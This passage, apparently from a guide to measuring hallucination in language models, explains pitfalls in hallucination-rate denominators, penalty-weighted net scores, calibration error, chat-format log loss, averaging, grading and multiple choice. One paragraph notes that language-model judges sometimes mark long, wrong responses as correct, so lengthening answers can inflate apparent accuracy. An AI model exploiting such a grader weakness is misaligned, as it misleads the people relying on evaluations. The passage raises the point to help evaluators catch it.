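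The hallucination rate's denominator can lower a model's overall score when the model learns something new. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its Intelligence Index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable 5.2 has 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions in every 100 questions. If it learned the answer to one of the nine, its accuracy would rise by 1 point, adding 0.10 to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, or by 2.9 points, subtracting 0.14, so the index would fall slightly.

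Readers can easily mistake the denominator of the hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on a DeepLearning.AI site, describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%. Those figures can't both be shares of total answers, because they add up to more than 100%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it was wrong on about 40% of all questions.

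#### A tie that depends on the penalty

The net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and a different penalty can change which model looks better. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon a net score of 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43, nearly a tie. Argon got 50% right and had a hallucination rate of 15%, so about 7.5% of its responses were wrong. GPT-6 Astra got 63% right and had a hallucination rate of 51%, so about 19% were wrong. With no penalty, GPT-6 Astra leads by 13 points. With a penalty of 3, Argon would lead by about 28 to 6, although the models might have answered differently if the instructions had mentioned that penalty.

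Results from the two versions can't be mixed, because the newer one leaves out questions that had become too easy. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the older version and 4% on the newer one, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%.

### Errors to avoid

#### Comparing ECE between models of different accuracy

As an earlier section showed, ECE can change when only accuracy does, so a hard test makes an overconfident model look worse calibrated. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, has a published calibration error for each model. When Kalai and colleagues checked in mid-2025, no model scored above 30% and most had calibration errors above 70%.

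Calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that reports 0% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong, and the highest possible calibration error if they are all correct.

#### Scoring a chat model on text outside its format

A chat model has learned to write replies in a conversation, with special markers around each turn. If an evaluator gives it a newspaper article without those markers, it may put some probability on a greeting or the end of a turn, which raises its log loss for reasons unrelated to facts. The base model doesn't have this problem, so the comparison exaggerates how much post-training worsens prediction.

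One remedy is to report the loss on human-written replies to questions alongside the loss on bare text. The replies are placed inside the chat format for the chat model and after a plain question for the base model. If the chat model's loss is higher than the base model's on bare text but not on the replies, the unfamiliar format is the likely cause. Comparing several strengths of one intervention on the same chat model largely avoids the problem, since the format is equally unfamiliar at every strength.

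#### Averaging away rare facts

The birthday example showed that a large change on one question per 1,000 tokens moves perplexity by only 0.4%. An average over questions can also hide large changes. Suppose 5% of a test's questions are about rare facts and the rest are about common ones. An intervention cuts the rate of false answers from 80% to 20% on rare facts and raises it from 2% to 5% on common ones. The overall rate falls only from 5.9% to 5.75%, because the two changes nearly cancel.

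#### Trusting the grader

A language model usually does the grading, and even a small rate of grading errors matters when wrong answers are scarce. If a grader marks 5% of right answers as wrong, it adds almost 3 percentage points of false errors for a model that gets 58% of questions right. A grader that unreliable would account for more than half of the 4.6% calculated above for Gemini 4 Carbon.

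Grading mistakes can also favour one version of a model over the other. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model judges sometimes mark long, wrong responses as correct, so an intervention that lengthens responses could appear to make them more accurate. Someone who doesn't know which version wrote each response should check a sample by hand, starting with the questions on which the two versions got different grades.

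#### Treating multiple choice as free writing

Suppose a test asks the calibrated predictor to pick Alexa's birthday from four possible dates. It gives each date a 25% probability and, over many such questions, is right 25% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. When asked the same question without options, it states a false date 90% of the time. The options had ruled out 361 of the 365 dates and left no way to abstain.
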